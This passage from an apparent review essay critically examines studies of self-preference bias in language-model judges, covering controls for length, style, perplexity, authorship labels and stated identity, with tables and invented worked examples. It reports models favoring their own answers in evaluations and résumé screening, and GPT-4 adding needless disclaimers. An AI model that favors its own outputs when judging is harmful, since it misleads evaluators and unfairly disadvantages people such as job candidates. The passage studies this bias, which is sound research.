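As with the neutral judge in the code study, only a difference in taste distorts the score. Using three gold judges helps if their biases point in different directions, but does little if they all favor long answers, as most of the judges in the *PRIMEAPE* comparison did. The same is true if they share a preference for certain formatting. Chen, Wang and colleagues controlled for length only by capping the answers.

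On 100 pairs of answers by two Llama models, the gold judges gave the larger model a win rate of 66% and people gave it 63%, with the same verdict on 74% of pairs. This agreement is good for open-ended answers, but the three-point difference in win rate is larger than several of the DBG scores. Three models of 32 billion parameters, two of them trained to reason, had DBG scores of only +0.6, +2.6 and +4.8, which are too close together to show whether reasoning reduces self-preference.

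The study's best evidence about style comes from a rewriting experiment. DeepSeek-V3 rewrote both models' answers in the same "attractive" style and no longer served as a gold judge. For the Llama 3.1 models before chat training, the DBG score fell from 18.7 to 7.2 for the 8B version and from 3.3 to 1.4 for the 70B version. Some of the apparent self-preference therefore probably came from style, though rewriting can also make answers more similar in quality and length.

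### The evaluator quality baseline

The comparison that Roytburg and colleagues applied to news summaries directly measures how the judge would have treated the same kind of mistake in a text it didn't write. Neither an answer key nor a gold judgment shows this. The comparison has four steps.

1. Take the pairs in which the judge's own answer deserved to lose to a reference model's, according to an answer key or gold judgment.
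2. For each question, find other models whose answers also deserved to lose to the reference.
3. Have the judge compare each of these control answers with the reference answer. Average its probabilities over both orders, and over the control answers if there are several.
4. Subtract the probability it gave the control answers from the probability it gave its own, and test whether the average difference is above zero.

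The judge can't favor itself in the control pairs, so any votes for the losing answer there must have another cause. The researchers reran four earlier studies this way, including the two described above, with 37,448 evaluation pairs in all. Only 51% of the earlier findings stayed statistically significant. Of the 54 results in the paper's main table, 28 are significant at the 5% level. Applying the Holm correction to the printed p-values leaves 21 significant.

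| Judge and task | Probability for own losing answer | Probability for others' losing answers | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, MATH500 | 32.9% | 37.6% | −4.7 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, MATH500 | 54.1% | 34.1% | +20.0 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, MMLU | 53.9% | 51.1% | +2.8 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, MMLU | 62.0% | 42.7% | +19.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, MMLU | 65.4% | 42.1% | +23.3 |
| Gemma 2 9B, AlpacaEval | 43.5% | 20.6% | +22.9 |

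The control removes nearly all the apparent self-preference of some judges but leaves about 20 points for others. On MMLU, the difference rises steadily with model size across five Qwen2.5 models, from 2.8 to 19.3 points, so the link between strength and harmful self-preference remains on that benchmark. The samples of wrong answers are small for strong models, only 20 for Qwen2.5-72B on MATH500.

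The paper also gives a figure of 89.6%, which Roytburg and colleagues describe in two ways. In a lay summary for the conference, they call it the share of reported instances without true self-preference. In the published paper's introduction, they call it the average share of measured self-preference that evaluator uncertainty accounts for, and in the conclusion they say that 10.4% exceeds the control. The table supports the paper's description. Dividing the probability for others' losing answers by the probability for the judge's own gives a share for each result, such as 63% for Qwen2.5-72B on MATH500. The average over the 50 results outside news summarization is 89.6%.

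The figure is an average of ratios, and it doesn't mean that nine cases out of ten are free of self-preference. It counts every vote for the judge's own losing answer as measured self-preference, including votes from a judge that picks at random. Judges that favored other models' mistakes over their own have ratios above 100%, which offset real self-preference in other judges. Qwen2.5-72B's 20 points of self-preference would matter in practice even though the control "explains" most of its votes.

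A judge may favor its own wrong answer because it still believes the conclusion, and matching answers by outcome doesn't rule this out. Roytburg and colleagues ran a stricter check, keeping only control answers with the same wrong conclusion as the judge's. Averaged over mathematics, code and MMLU, eight of eleven judges then showed no surplus for their own answers. The surplus was still 13 points for Llama 3.3 70B, 12 for Qwen2.5-32B and 8 for Qwen2.5-72B. Because both answers reach the same conclusion, belief in it can't easily explain these surpluses, but the judges' style of explanation could.

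The paper's argument from entropy is weaker. Entropy, which measures how uncertain a verdict is, was similar whether judges compared their own losing answers or other models'. But giving an answer a 70% probability of being better produces the same entropy as giving it 30%, so a judge could strongly favor itself without any change in entropy.

The control also complicates the finding about reasoning. With step-by-step reasoning on MMLU, four of five judges gave their own losing answers a higher probability than without it, yet the difference between those answers and the control answers fell for all five. On MATH500, this difference rose for three of five judges, and for Qwen2.5-14B it went from −2.8 to +18.4 points. These comparisons are rough because the runs with and without reasoning cover different numbers of wrong answers, but they give little support for a general claim that reasoning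 removes self-preference.

### An invented example

Suppose that on 80 questions a reference model is right and the judge is wrong. The judge has no preference for its own work, but it picks the longer answer 70% of the time. Its own answer is longer on 50 of the 80 questions, so it picks its own answer on 35 of those and on 9 of the other 30. In total it picks its own wrong answer on 44 of the 80, or 55%, which looks like serious harmful self-preference.

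Another model got the same 80 questions wrong, and its answers are also longer than the reference's on 50 of them. The judge picks these answers 44 times too, so the apparent self-preference disappears.

Now suppose the other model writes briefly, so that its wrong answers are longer on only 20 questions. The judge picks them on 14 of those and on 18 of the other 60, or 40% in total. A judge that chooses only by length now shows 15 points of self-preference under the evaluator quality baseline. Roytburg and colleagues match control answers by outcome but not by length or style, so length or style could partly explain the differences that remain in their results.

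### Pairs of equal quality

Another control is to compare answers of about the same quality. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to score 20 models' answers to 100 questions on a ten-point scale. Two answers count as equal if their average scores differ by at most 0.25. The method takes the rate at which a judge picks its own answer in such pairs and subtracts a baseline calculated without the judge's answers, which should remove position effects and general tastes in style.

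Yang and colleagues also drop any judge that picks the better answer in fewer than 80% of clear-cut pairs, to avoid mistaking random judging for fairness. Among the remaining judges, capable models were often no less biased than weaker ones, and sometimes more biased.

"Equal" is approximate, because the two scorers differed by 0.54 points on average when they rated the same answer, which is more than twice the threshold. They also scored depth as one of five criteria, so a long answer could offset a lower accuracy score with a higher depth score and count as equal to a short, correct one.

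### Corrections to a model's own draft

A test can avoid differences between texts by showing the same text to the model that wrote it and to another model. In *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision*, Guey and Bougault (2026) tested whether models resist valid corrections to their own drafts. They used IFEval, a benchmark of instructions that a program can check, such as writing everything in capital letters or including a certain word. With these checks, they confirmed that each draft broke an instruction and that a small edit fixed the violation without breaking another instruction.

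The model that wrote the draft accepted or rejected the edit in the same conversation. A model from another family judged the same draft and edit in a new conversation. Across 85 drafts, the models that wrote the drafts rejected 15.3% of the valid edits, and the other models rejected 20.4%. The difference of −5.1 percentage points (95% confidence interval −12.9 to +2.7) is in the opposite direction from self-preference but could be due to chance.

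| Author | Drafts | Author rejected | Other model rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 34 | 13.7% | 8.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 19 | 17.5% | 15.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 19 | 15.8% | 29.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 13 | 15.4% | 43.6% |

The models that wrote the drafts rejected edits at similar rates, while the other models' rejection rates varied widely. If every comparison model had rejected 8.8% of the edits, the overall gap would have been +6.5 points instead of −5.1. A strict comparison model can therefore hide a model's tendency to reject edits to its own work. A smaller pilot avoided this problem by having the same model judge each edit twice. It accepted 44.3% of the edits when the draft was labeled as its own and 43.5% when the draft was labeled as another model's, but the pilot had only 11 drafts and the label was false or at best unverified.

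Guey and Bougault warn that they can't exclude effects smaller than about 13 points. They also tested only mid-tier models on narrow corrections. Noticing that a required word is missing doesn't take taste, so the result may not carry over to judging essays, where preferences can affect the verdict more. Within those limits, the design controls for length and style better than any other in this section, because both models see the same words.

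### Résumé screening

Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, report some of the largest effects in the literature. They used 2,245 résumés that people wrote before language models came into wide use. Several models read each résumé without its opening summary and wrote a new summary. Each model then compared its own summary with the human one, without seeing the rest of the résumé, and picked the stronger candidate.

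After adjustment for features of the text, the larger models' estimated self-preference was 67% to 82%. Each figure is the difference between two probabilities, so GPT-4o's 82% means that it picked its own summary an estimated 91% of the time and the human one 9%. In simulated hiring rounds, candidates with a summary written by the judging model were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted.

Xu and colleagues controlled for length by asking the models for 30 to 80 words, the range of the middle half of the human summaries, and by including word count in the regression. The human summaries ranged from 3 to 1,216 words, so many pairs still differed greatly in length, and the adjustment depends on the regression describing the effect of length correctly. The regression also controls for long words, tone, grammar and overlap with the rest of the résumé.

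Quality is harder to adjust for, because the models could add facts from the whole résumé. One applicant's own summary mentions a friendly attitude and skill at solving network issues. GPT-4o's version lists a degree, two languages and experience as a teacher, nursing aide, receptionist and cook, which gives more information to a judge that sees only the summaries. When the researchers asked models to polish the human summary without adding anything, GPT-4o's adjusted self-preference fell from 82% to about 49%, and Llama 3.3 70B's from 79% to about 69%. Some of the large remaining preference may be deserved, because the prompt asked for clearer and more polished text.

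Human raters provide a more direct check. Three of the models still chose their own summaries over human ones when the raters preferred the human ones. This is good evidence of an unjustified preference for machine-written summaries, although each rater saw only 30 pairs. It doesn't show that the models favor their own summaries in particular, because no model had to choose between a human summary and another model's.

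Comparisons between models suggest that much of the effect isn't specific to the judge's own writing. GPT-4o picked DeepSeek-V3's summaries over its own about 70% of the time, while DeepSeek itself picked them 64% of the time. DeepSeek favored its own summaries over Llama's by 69 points, but this shrank to 15.5 after adjustment. Measured against human ratings, no model showed significant self-preference over another.

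The proposed fixes don't isolate self-recognition either. Telling judges to ignore whether a person or an AI wrote the text reduced Llama's preference from 79% to 30%, but that instruction applies to all AI writing, not only the judge's own. Adding two small models and taking a majority vote reduced the large models' preferences to between 23% and 30%. Replacing the small models with coin flips would still halve any preference, including a justified one.

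### Which surface explanations remain

The remedies remove different explanations, so a result that survives one may still fail another.

| Remedy | Explanation it removes | Surface explanation it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Answer key | The judge's answer was correct | Its wrong answer was longer, better formatted or more persuasive |
| Gold judgments | The answer was better by the gold judges' standards | The judge likes length or style more than the gold judges do |
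| Evaluator quality baseline | The judge is equally poor at judging others' losing answers | Its own losing answers differ in length or style from the control answers |
| Same draft for author and other model | The texts differed | None from the draft itself, but the two judges may differ in strictness or taste |
| Regression on text features | The measured features, if the regression fits | Unmeasured style, added information and a general liking for machine-written text |

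Putting the rule through the same formula as the judge adds a surface-feature baseline to the first three without new model calls. For harmful self-preference, this means counting how often the judge's wrong answer is the longer one; for the DBG score, subtracting the gold win rate from the share of pairs in which the judge's answer is longer; and for the evaluator quality baseline, comparing how often the rule picks the judge's losing answers with how often it picks the control answers. In the invented example with the brief control model, the rule picks them 62.5% and 25% of the time. This 37.5-point difference is a clear sign that length could have produced the judge's 15 points. Where the rule shows no difference, length is an unlikely cause, but the judge may still favor its own wording because that wording is familiar.

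## Separating self-preference from a liking for familiar style

A judge may pick its own wrong answers more often than other models' wrong answers without knowing which ones it wrote. At least three explanations fit such a result:

- **Recognition:** the judge identifies the text as its own and favors it for that reason.
- **Familiarity:** the judge favors wording that it finds predictable, and its own wording is usually the most predictable to it.
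- **General taste:** the judge likes certain features in anyone's work, such as docstrings in code, and its own texts have them.

| Change to the test | Recognition | Familiarity | General taste |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rival's text is equally predictable to the judge | Still favors its own | No preference | Depends on the features |
| The rival's text has the same features | Still favors its own | Favors the more predictable text | No preference |
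| The judge is told that someone else wrote its text | Preference falls | No change | No change |

Self-preference and a liking for familiar style can overlap. A judge might treat predictable wording as a sign that it wrote a text, and then favor the text for that reason. Such a judge would also label predictable texts by other writers as its own, but Ackerman and Panickssery found little sign of this in Llama 3 8B.

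### Perplexity

The usual measure of familiarity is perplexity. A language model reads a text one token at a time and gives each possible next token a probability. For a text of N tokens whose actual tokens received probabilities p₁ to p_N,

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N)

Suppose a model gives the four tokens of a short answer probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25. Their product is 1/64, so the answer's perplexity is the fourth root of 64, or about 2.8. On average, the model was about as uncertain as if it were choosing among three equally likely tokens. If the four tokens of another answer get 0.1, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05, the product is 1/10,000 and the perplexity is 10. The first answer is much more familiar to this model, but the second could be more predictable to another model.

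Perplexity is an average per token, so a text doesn't score higher for being longer. However, fluent or conventional writing tends to have low perplexity for many models. A preference for low perplexity may therefore be partly a preference for good writing, so a test of familiarity needs an independent estimate of quality.

### Familiar text by any author

Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2025), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, used votes from Chatbot Arena as that estimate. They had eight models judge pairs of existing answers in both orders, and measured bias as

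P(judge picks its own | people prefer its own) − P(judge picks the other | people prefer the other)

People preferred GPT-4's answer in 1,960 pairs, and GPT-4 agreed in 1,852 of them, or 94.5%. In the 278 pairs where people preferred the other model's answer, GPT-4 agreed in 118, or 42.5%. The difference between these rates gives GPT-4 a bias score of 0.52, the highest of the eight models. Three weaker models had negative scores, meaning they undervalued their own answers.

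This measure can show a large bias where there is none. Suppose a model's answer is better in 950 of 1,000 pairs, people vote for the worse answer 10% of the time, and the model judges every pair correctly. People will prefer the other answer in 140 pairs and be wrong in 95 of them. The model agrees with people on 99% of the pairs in which they prefer its answer and on 32% of the rest, which gives a measured bias of 0.67. GPT-4 also won most of its pairs, so some of its 0.52 could come from mistaken or arbitrary votes.

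To find the cause of the bias, Wataoka and colleagues grouped pairs of answers by the difference in perplexity between the two, then compared how often the judge and people chose the same answer. Four of the six models they could test favored low perplexity more strongly than people did, as did Llama 2 and Llama 3 models in a follow-up.

They then separated pairs that included the judge's own answer from pairs that didn't. For four of the six models, answers won at about the same rate in both groups when the difference in perplexity was the same. On average, all six also assigned lower perplexity to their own answers than to other models' answers. A judge that prefers answers with lower perplexity would therefore tend to favor its own, even without recognizing them.

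This is good evidence of a liking for familiar style in those models, but most of them were weak even in 2023. The researchers couldn't get perplexities for GPT-4, which had the largest bias. In the Llama follow-up, they couldn't compare the models' own answers with other answers because the Arena data had no human votes on the Llama models' answers. Low perplexity may also correlate with length or stock phrasing, which the comparison didn't control for.

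One of GPT-4's verdicts suggests a general taste for disclaimers rather than self-preference. When asked to list blue items, GPT-4 first explained that it couldn't see the user's surroundings, while GPT-3.5 just gave a list. People and GPT-3.5 preferred the plain list, but GPT-4 preferred its own answer. A model that has learned to add such disclaimers may also rate answers that contain them higher.

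If a judge favors its own answers because their style is familiar, "self-preference" is a misleading name, but the bias can do more damage than favoritism toward one model. The judge would also overrate models trained on similar data or on its own output, so barring it from judging its own answers wouldn't make a leaderboard fair. It would underrate accurate answers written in an unusual style. Using it to train another model would push that model toward wording to which the judge already assigns high probability.

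### Familiarity and shared taste

*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* tested whether self-preference disappears among texts of similar perplexity. The researchers divided all outputs into quarters by how predictable each of nine open-weight judges found them, then compared how often judges wrongly passed their own failures and those of unrelated models. On programming tasks, judges were 1.48 times as likely to pass their own failures as those of unrelated models in the most predictable quarter (95% confidence interval 1.10 to 2.61). In the same quarter, the ratio was 1.03 for medical conversations and 0.94 for instruction-following.

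Perplexity therefore doesn't seem to explain all of the effect on code. However, texts within a quarter still differ in perplexity, and a judge's own outputs may be the most predictable among them. The other quarters contain too few of the judges' own outputs for a useful comparison. A judge may also misunderstand a problem in the same way when judging as it did when answering.

Another approach is to have several models judge one another's texts. If models A and B both prefer A's text, they share a taste, whereas recognition would lead each to favor its own. In *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, Dmitrij Żatuchin reanalyzed an experiment by Laurito and others in which five models chose between human and machine descriptions of products, research papers and films. The same five models had written the machine descriptions. His regression is

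y = μ + a + b + γ·own

Here y is how often a judge chose a given model's text over the human-written one, μ is the overall level, a is how attractive all judges found that model's texts, and b is how much the judge favored machine text in general. The last term, γ, is any extra preference for the judge's own text.

For products, judges chose their own model's description 78.8% of the time and other models' descriptions 77.5%. Across all three datasets, γ was 1.9 percentage points (95% confidence interval −0.8 to 4.6), not significantly different from zero. Yet every judge chose GPT-4's product descriptions over human ones 77–95% of the time, compared with 36% for people. Żatuchin estimates that the experiment had a 97% chance of detecting an extra preference of five points, so a large effect is unlikely, but the experiment could have missed one of two or three points.

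A preference shared by the models explains these results better than each model recognizing its own text. That preference could still come from familiarity, since machine text may be more predictable than human text to all five models. The results also come from models such as GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 70B, which are no longer the strongest.

The same analysis showed a clear own-model effect in an experiment by Tan and others (not the group behind JudgeBench), in which four models answered questions using one retrieved passage and one written by a model. A passage written by the answering model usually repeats the answer it would give without any passage, so the preference could be for that answer rather than for the author or the wording.

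*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* removed the models' own wording from the comparison. Ten models each chose 20 story elements from the same list of 200 prewritten sentences, then rated their own and one another's selections without labels. A simple classifier could identify which model had made a selection 50.7% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. But after adjustment for the quality of the selections and the strictness of the judges, eight judges gave their own selections only 0.003 points more on a seven-point scale. The analysis excluded the other two judges because they gave nearly everything the same score.

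The paper treats this as evidence against familiarity, since a model's own selections should be the most familiar to it. But perplexity concerns wording, and no judge had written any of the sentences, so the test should show no preference even if judges favor their own phrasing. The result does suggest that judges don't automatically favor content typical of their own choices.

### Changing the words of an answer

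In *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, Taslim Mahbub and Shi Feng changed the wording of answers to make them harder for judges to recognize. They used 2,086 multiple-choice questions on long passages from QuALITY, a reading comprehension dataset. Five models each chose an option and gave a short reason for it. The models then judged pairs of these answers in both orders, with access to the passage. The researchers dropped verdicts that changed with the order and kept only pairs with one correct answer. They focused mainly on pairs where the judge's own answer was wrong.

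Another model, Llama 3.3 70B, replaced two words in the judge's answer with synonyms. All five judges then picked the correct answer more often. The paper shows those results only in charts but gives figures for four additional judges:

| Judge | Picks the correct answer over its own: before | After | Identifies its own answer: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 26.8% | 33.5% | 8.3% | 7.1% |
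| Kimi K2 | 28.8% | 32.2% | 67.0% | 65.9% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 28.3% | 31.4% | 76.2% | 72.9% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 60.6% | 63.9% | 46.2% | 42.8% |

The synonyms did not noticeably damage the answers. Thirty annotators compared 500 answers before and after the change and found no difference in quality. Altering an answer also changed a judge's preference much less when the judge hadn't written that answer.

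Mahbub and Feng conclude that synonym swaps reduce self-preference by making an answer harder to recognize, but a preference for familiar wording would produce the same result. Their idea came from methods for detecting machine text, which rely on small edits raising perplexity most for the model that wrote the text. Swapping two words therefore makes an answer less predictable, especially to the model that wrote it, and a judge that favored predictable wording would rate it lower.

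Mistral's results are especially hard to explain by recognition. It had the largest change in preference. Before the change, it identified its own answers only 8.3% of the time, yet it chose its own wrong answer in 73% of cases. The recognition score may count order-dependent replies as errors and covers a wider set of pairs, but Mistral didn't need to identify an answer as its own to prefer it.

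Some of the effect that the synonyms reduced may not have been self-preference. Roytburg and colleagues applied their evaluator quality baseline to three of the original five judges. Qwen2.5-7B gave its own wrong answers an average probability of 30.0% and other models' wrong answers 36.5%. Llama 3.1 8B also favored other models' wrong answers, by 41.1% to 33.5%. Only Llama 4 Scout favored its own, by 35.3% to 28.8%.

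The edits can also make a judge less accurate. When Mahbub and Feng included pairs in which the judge's own answer was correct, overall accuracy rose for six of nine judges, by as much as 5.4 points. But it fell by 2.8 points for DeepSeek-V3, which had shown some of the strongest self-preference. The edit made DeepSeek-V3 less likely to choose its own answers even when they were right.

### Why the preference came back

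The researchers then tried to remove the difference in style completely by having the judge paraphrase its competitor's answer, so that both would be in the judge's style. If style were the only cause of self-preference, the judge should have chosen the correct answer more often. Instead, it chose its own wrong answer more often than it had with the unaltered answers, and became better at recognizing its own answer.

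Mahbub and Feng attribute this to "shared belief", meaning that once the styles match, the judge picks the answer it agrees with. It may also pick that answer when asked which one it wrote, which would explain the higher recognition scores.

The judge became less accurate after paraphrasing, which suggests that paraphrasing did not simply make differences in quality easier to detect. The competitor's answer is correct in these pairs, so a judge better able to detect quality should have become more accurate. Paraphrasing might still have made the content clearer to the judge, which then misjudged it. That possibility is hard to distinguish from shared belief, and under either explanation the judge could favor the same conclusion just as much if another author had written it.

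Paraphrasing could also have made the competitor's answer worse. The judge had got the question wrong, so when paraphrasing it may have weakened an argument for a conclusion that differed from its own. The paper reports quality checks for the synonyms but not for the paraphrases. An outside judge could compare each paraphrase with the original answer to see whether it had lost anything.

The difference may come from which model rewrites which answer. In the study by Chen, Wang and colleagues, DeepSeek-V3 rewrote both answers, and apparent self-preference fell instead of rising. Rewriting both in a humorous style, for instance, lowered Qwen2.5-7B's DBG score from 8.4 to 5.9 points. A neutral model that rewrites both answers has less opportunity to favor one.

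In a further test, Mahbub and Feng examined whether a judge would favor its own answer or its own writing style. They paired the judge's wrong option with a reason written by the competitor, and the competitor's correct option with a reason written by the judge. The three stronger judges became more likely to choose the correct option, while the two weaker judges became less likely. Mahbub and Feng conclude that strong judges recognize and prefer their own writing. But stronger models probably write better reasons, so a judge that chose the better explanation would behave the same way. Having a third model judge the same pairs would help distinguish these possibilities.

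A smaller experiment on code also gives limited support to recognition as the explanation. An outside model restyled solutions by Llama 3.3 70B without changing their output. When the restyled solutions were compared with GPT-3.5's correct ones, the judge's accuracy rose from 22.7% to 54.6%, but its ability to identify its own code barely changed, from 13.6% to 14.3%. Judging by the percentages, the experiment probably used only about 22 pairs, so it is weak evidence in either direction.

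### Self-bias and family bias in one regression

Familiarity should also lead judges to favor close relatives, which often share training data. Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, estimated a judge's bias toward its own answers and toward its family's answers together. Nine models from the Claude, GPT, Llama and Mistral families answered 596 prompts, and each then rated all 5,364 answers on up to six qualities, such as completeness and faithfulness. Three trained people also rated each answer. Leaving out constants for the overall level and for each quality, the regression is

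judge's score = δ + β × human score + γ × own + λ × family + error

The terms have these meanings:

- δ is how generous the judge is in general.
- β is how closely its scores follow human scores.
- γ is the extra credit it gives its own answers.
- λ is the extra credit it gives other models in its family.

"Own" is 1 for the judge's own answers and 0 otherwise. "Family" is 1 only for answers from other models in the judge's family, so no answer is counted under both. Suppose the coefficient on the human score, β, is 0.8, the coefficient on "Own", γ, is 0.25, and the other terms are zero. If people give two answers 0.5 each, the judge gives another model's answer 0.40 and its own 0.65.

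GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet overrated their own answers, while Llama 3 8B underrated its own, mainly on faithfulness. GPT and Claude judges also favored other models from their own families, but Llama and Mistral judges did not. The effects were small, around 0.02 on a scale where most average scores were above 0.90, but they were about as large as the difference between GPT-4o's and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores, so they could change the ranking of those two models.

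The estimates assume that the human scores measure quality accurately and that the judge's scores rise roughly linearly with them. They also assume that people and judges share any other preferences, such as those for length or style, because a difference in taste can be mistaken for self-bias here, as it can with gold judgments.

Errors in the human scores can make a fair judge look biased. Suppose a fair judge's own answers are 0.10 better than the others, but noisy ratings reduce the estimated β from 1 to 0.5. The regression then predicts that the judge will score its own answers only 0.05 higher, and the other 0.05 appears as bias. Such errors would make strong models look biased toward themselves and weak models against themselves. Agreement between the raters was low by a standard measure (Krippendorff's α of 0.28, where 1 is perfect), although all three gave the same score 81% of the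 time.

Spiliopoulou and colleagues checked several of these assumptions. Their estimates barely changed when they added each answer's length to the regression or allowed a curved relationship between human and judge scores. They also replaced the human ratings with ratings from models in an unrelated family, which should remove any preference that all language models share. GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet still favored their own answers. The remaining bias could come from recognition, familiarity or a preference particular to each model, since the regression doesn't include perplexity or style.

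### Changing only the stated identity

A more direct test of the role of "self" keeps the text the same and changes only what the model is told about its identity. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji, 2025) did this with a word-association task. A model saw two names, such as "GPT" and "Gemini", and placed one of them beside each word in a list of good and bad words. A score of 100% means the model always matched its own name with good words and the other name with bad ones, and 50% means no preference.

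In its web interface, GPT-4o scored 98.4% against Gemini. Through the API, which developers use to build software on a model, it scored 52.7%. Some models don't reliably identify themselves when used this way, and GPT-4o said it was Claude when asked which version of Claude it was. The researchers then added one line to the API's system prompt, stating either the model's real identity or that of its rival in the comparison.

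| Model and comparison | Told its real identity | Told it was the rival |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, GPT over Gemini | 94.3% | 0.2% |
| GPT-4o, GPT over Claude | 91.2% | 0.4% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, Gemini over GPT | 98.9% | 55.6% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, Gemini over Claude | 89.5% | 11.8% |

The names and words were the same in both conditions, so the list's length, formatting and perplexity can't explain the change. The models also favored an invented rival called Kingo when told that they were Kingo, which had no reputation that could explain the preference.

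The stated identity also affected ratings of job candidates who praised one of the models, and of security software and medical chatbots built on these models. In 20 of 24 tests, the model gave a significantly higher rating to the option linked with its assigned identity, though the differences were usually small. When told that it was ChatGPT, GPT-4o gave 5.17 to a candidate who praised GPT and 4.98 to one who praised Gemini. When told that it was Gemini, it gave them 5.05 and 5.12, respectively.

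Lehr and colleagues conclude that knowing its identity causes a model to favor itself. Their evidence is strong that an assigned identity changes a model's answers about names and products linked to names. But the model might favor that identity because it is playing the role in its instructions. The study also did not ask models to judge unlabeled text, so the results don't show that a model can identify its own writing or that it favors that writing because it recognizes it.

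Labels that don't name a model bring the test closer to ordinary judging. In the second part of *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, judges rated the same story selections described either as "your own selection" or as the work of "another language model". The "your own" label raised scores by 0.43 points on the seven-point scale, regardless of the selection's actual source, and all ten judges gave higher scores under it. A model's reputation could explain the effect of swapping names in the original summarization study, but it can't explain this result.

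The labels also affected scores for rewritten research proposals. Labeling a proposal "your own" raised its overall score by 0.20 points out of ten and its novelty score by 0.24, but lowered its feasibility score by 0.12. A pipeline that asks a model to improve "your previous answer" may therefore introduce bias through the prompt alone.

Hiding authorship does not necessarily remove the bias. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, every judge ranked its own answer higher than outside judges did, even when the models' names were hidden. Revealing which model had written each answer reduced this preference by about 8%. The judges may have recognized their own answers, but they may also have favored familiar wording, answers that matched their medical beliefs, or a certain kind of explanation.

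Through the API, GPT-4o had almost no preference for the name "GPT" until the researchers told it who it was, so its attitude to its own name is unlikely to explain its preferences in blind tests. It could still favor text that it associates with itself without knowing its name. A more direct test would assign GPT-4o different identities before a blind comparison of its own texts with Gemini's. If it began to favor Gemini's texts when told that it was Gemini, it would have to be connecting their style with that name. If it still favored its own texts, the stated identity would not be driving the preference, and familiarity or general taste would be a more likely explanation.
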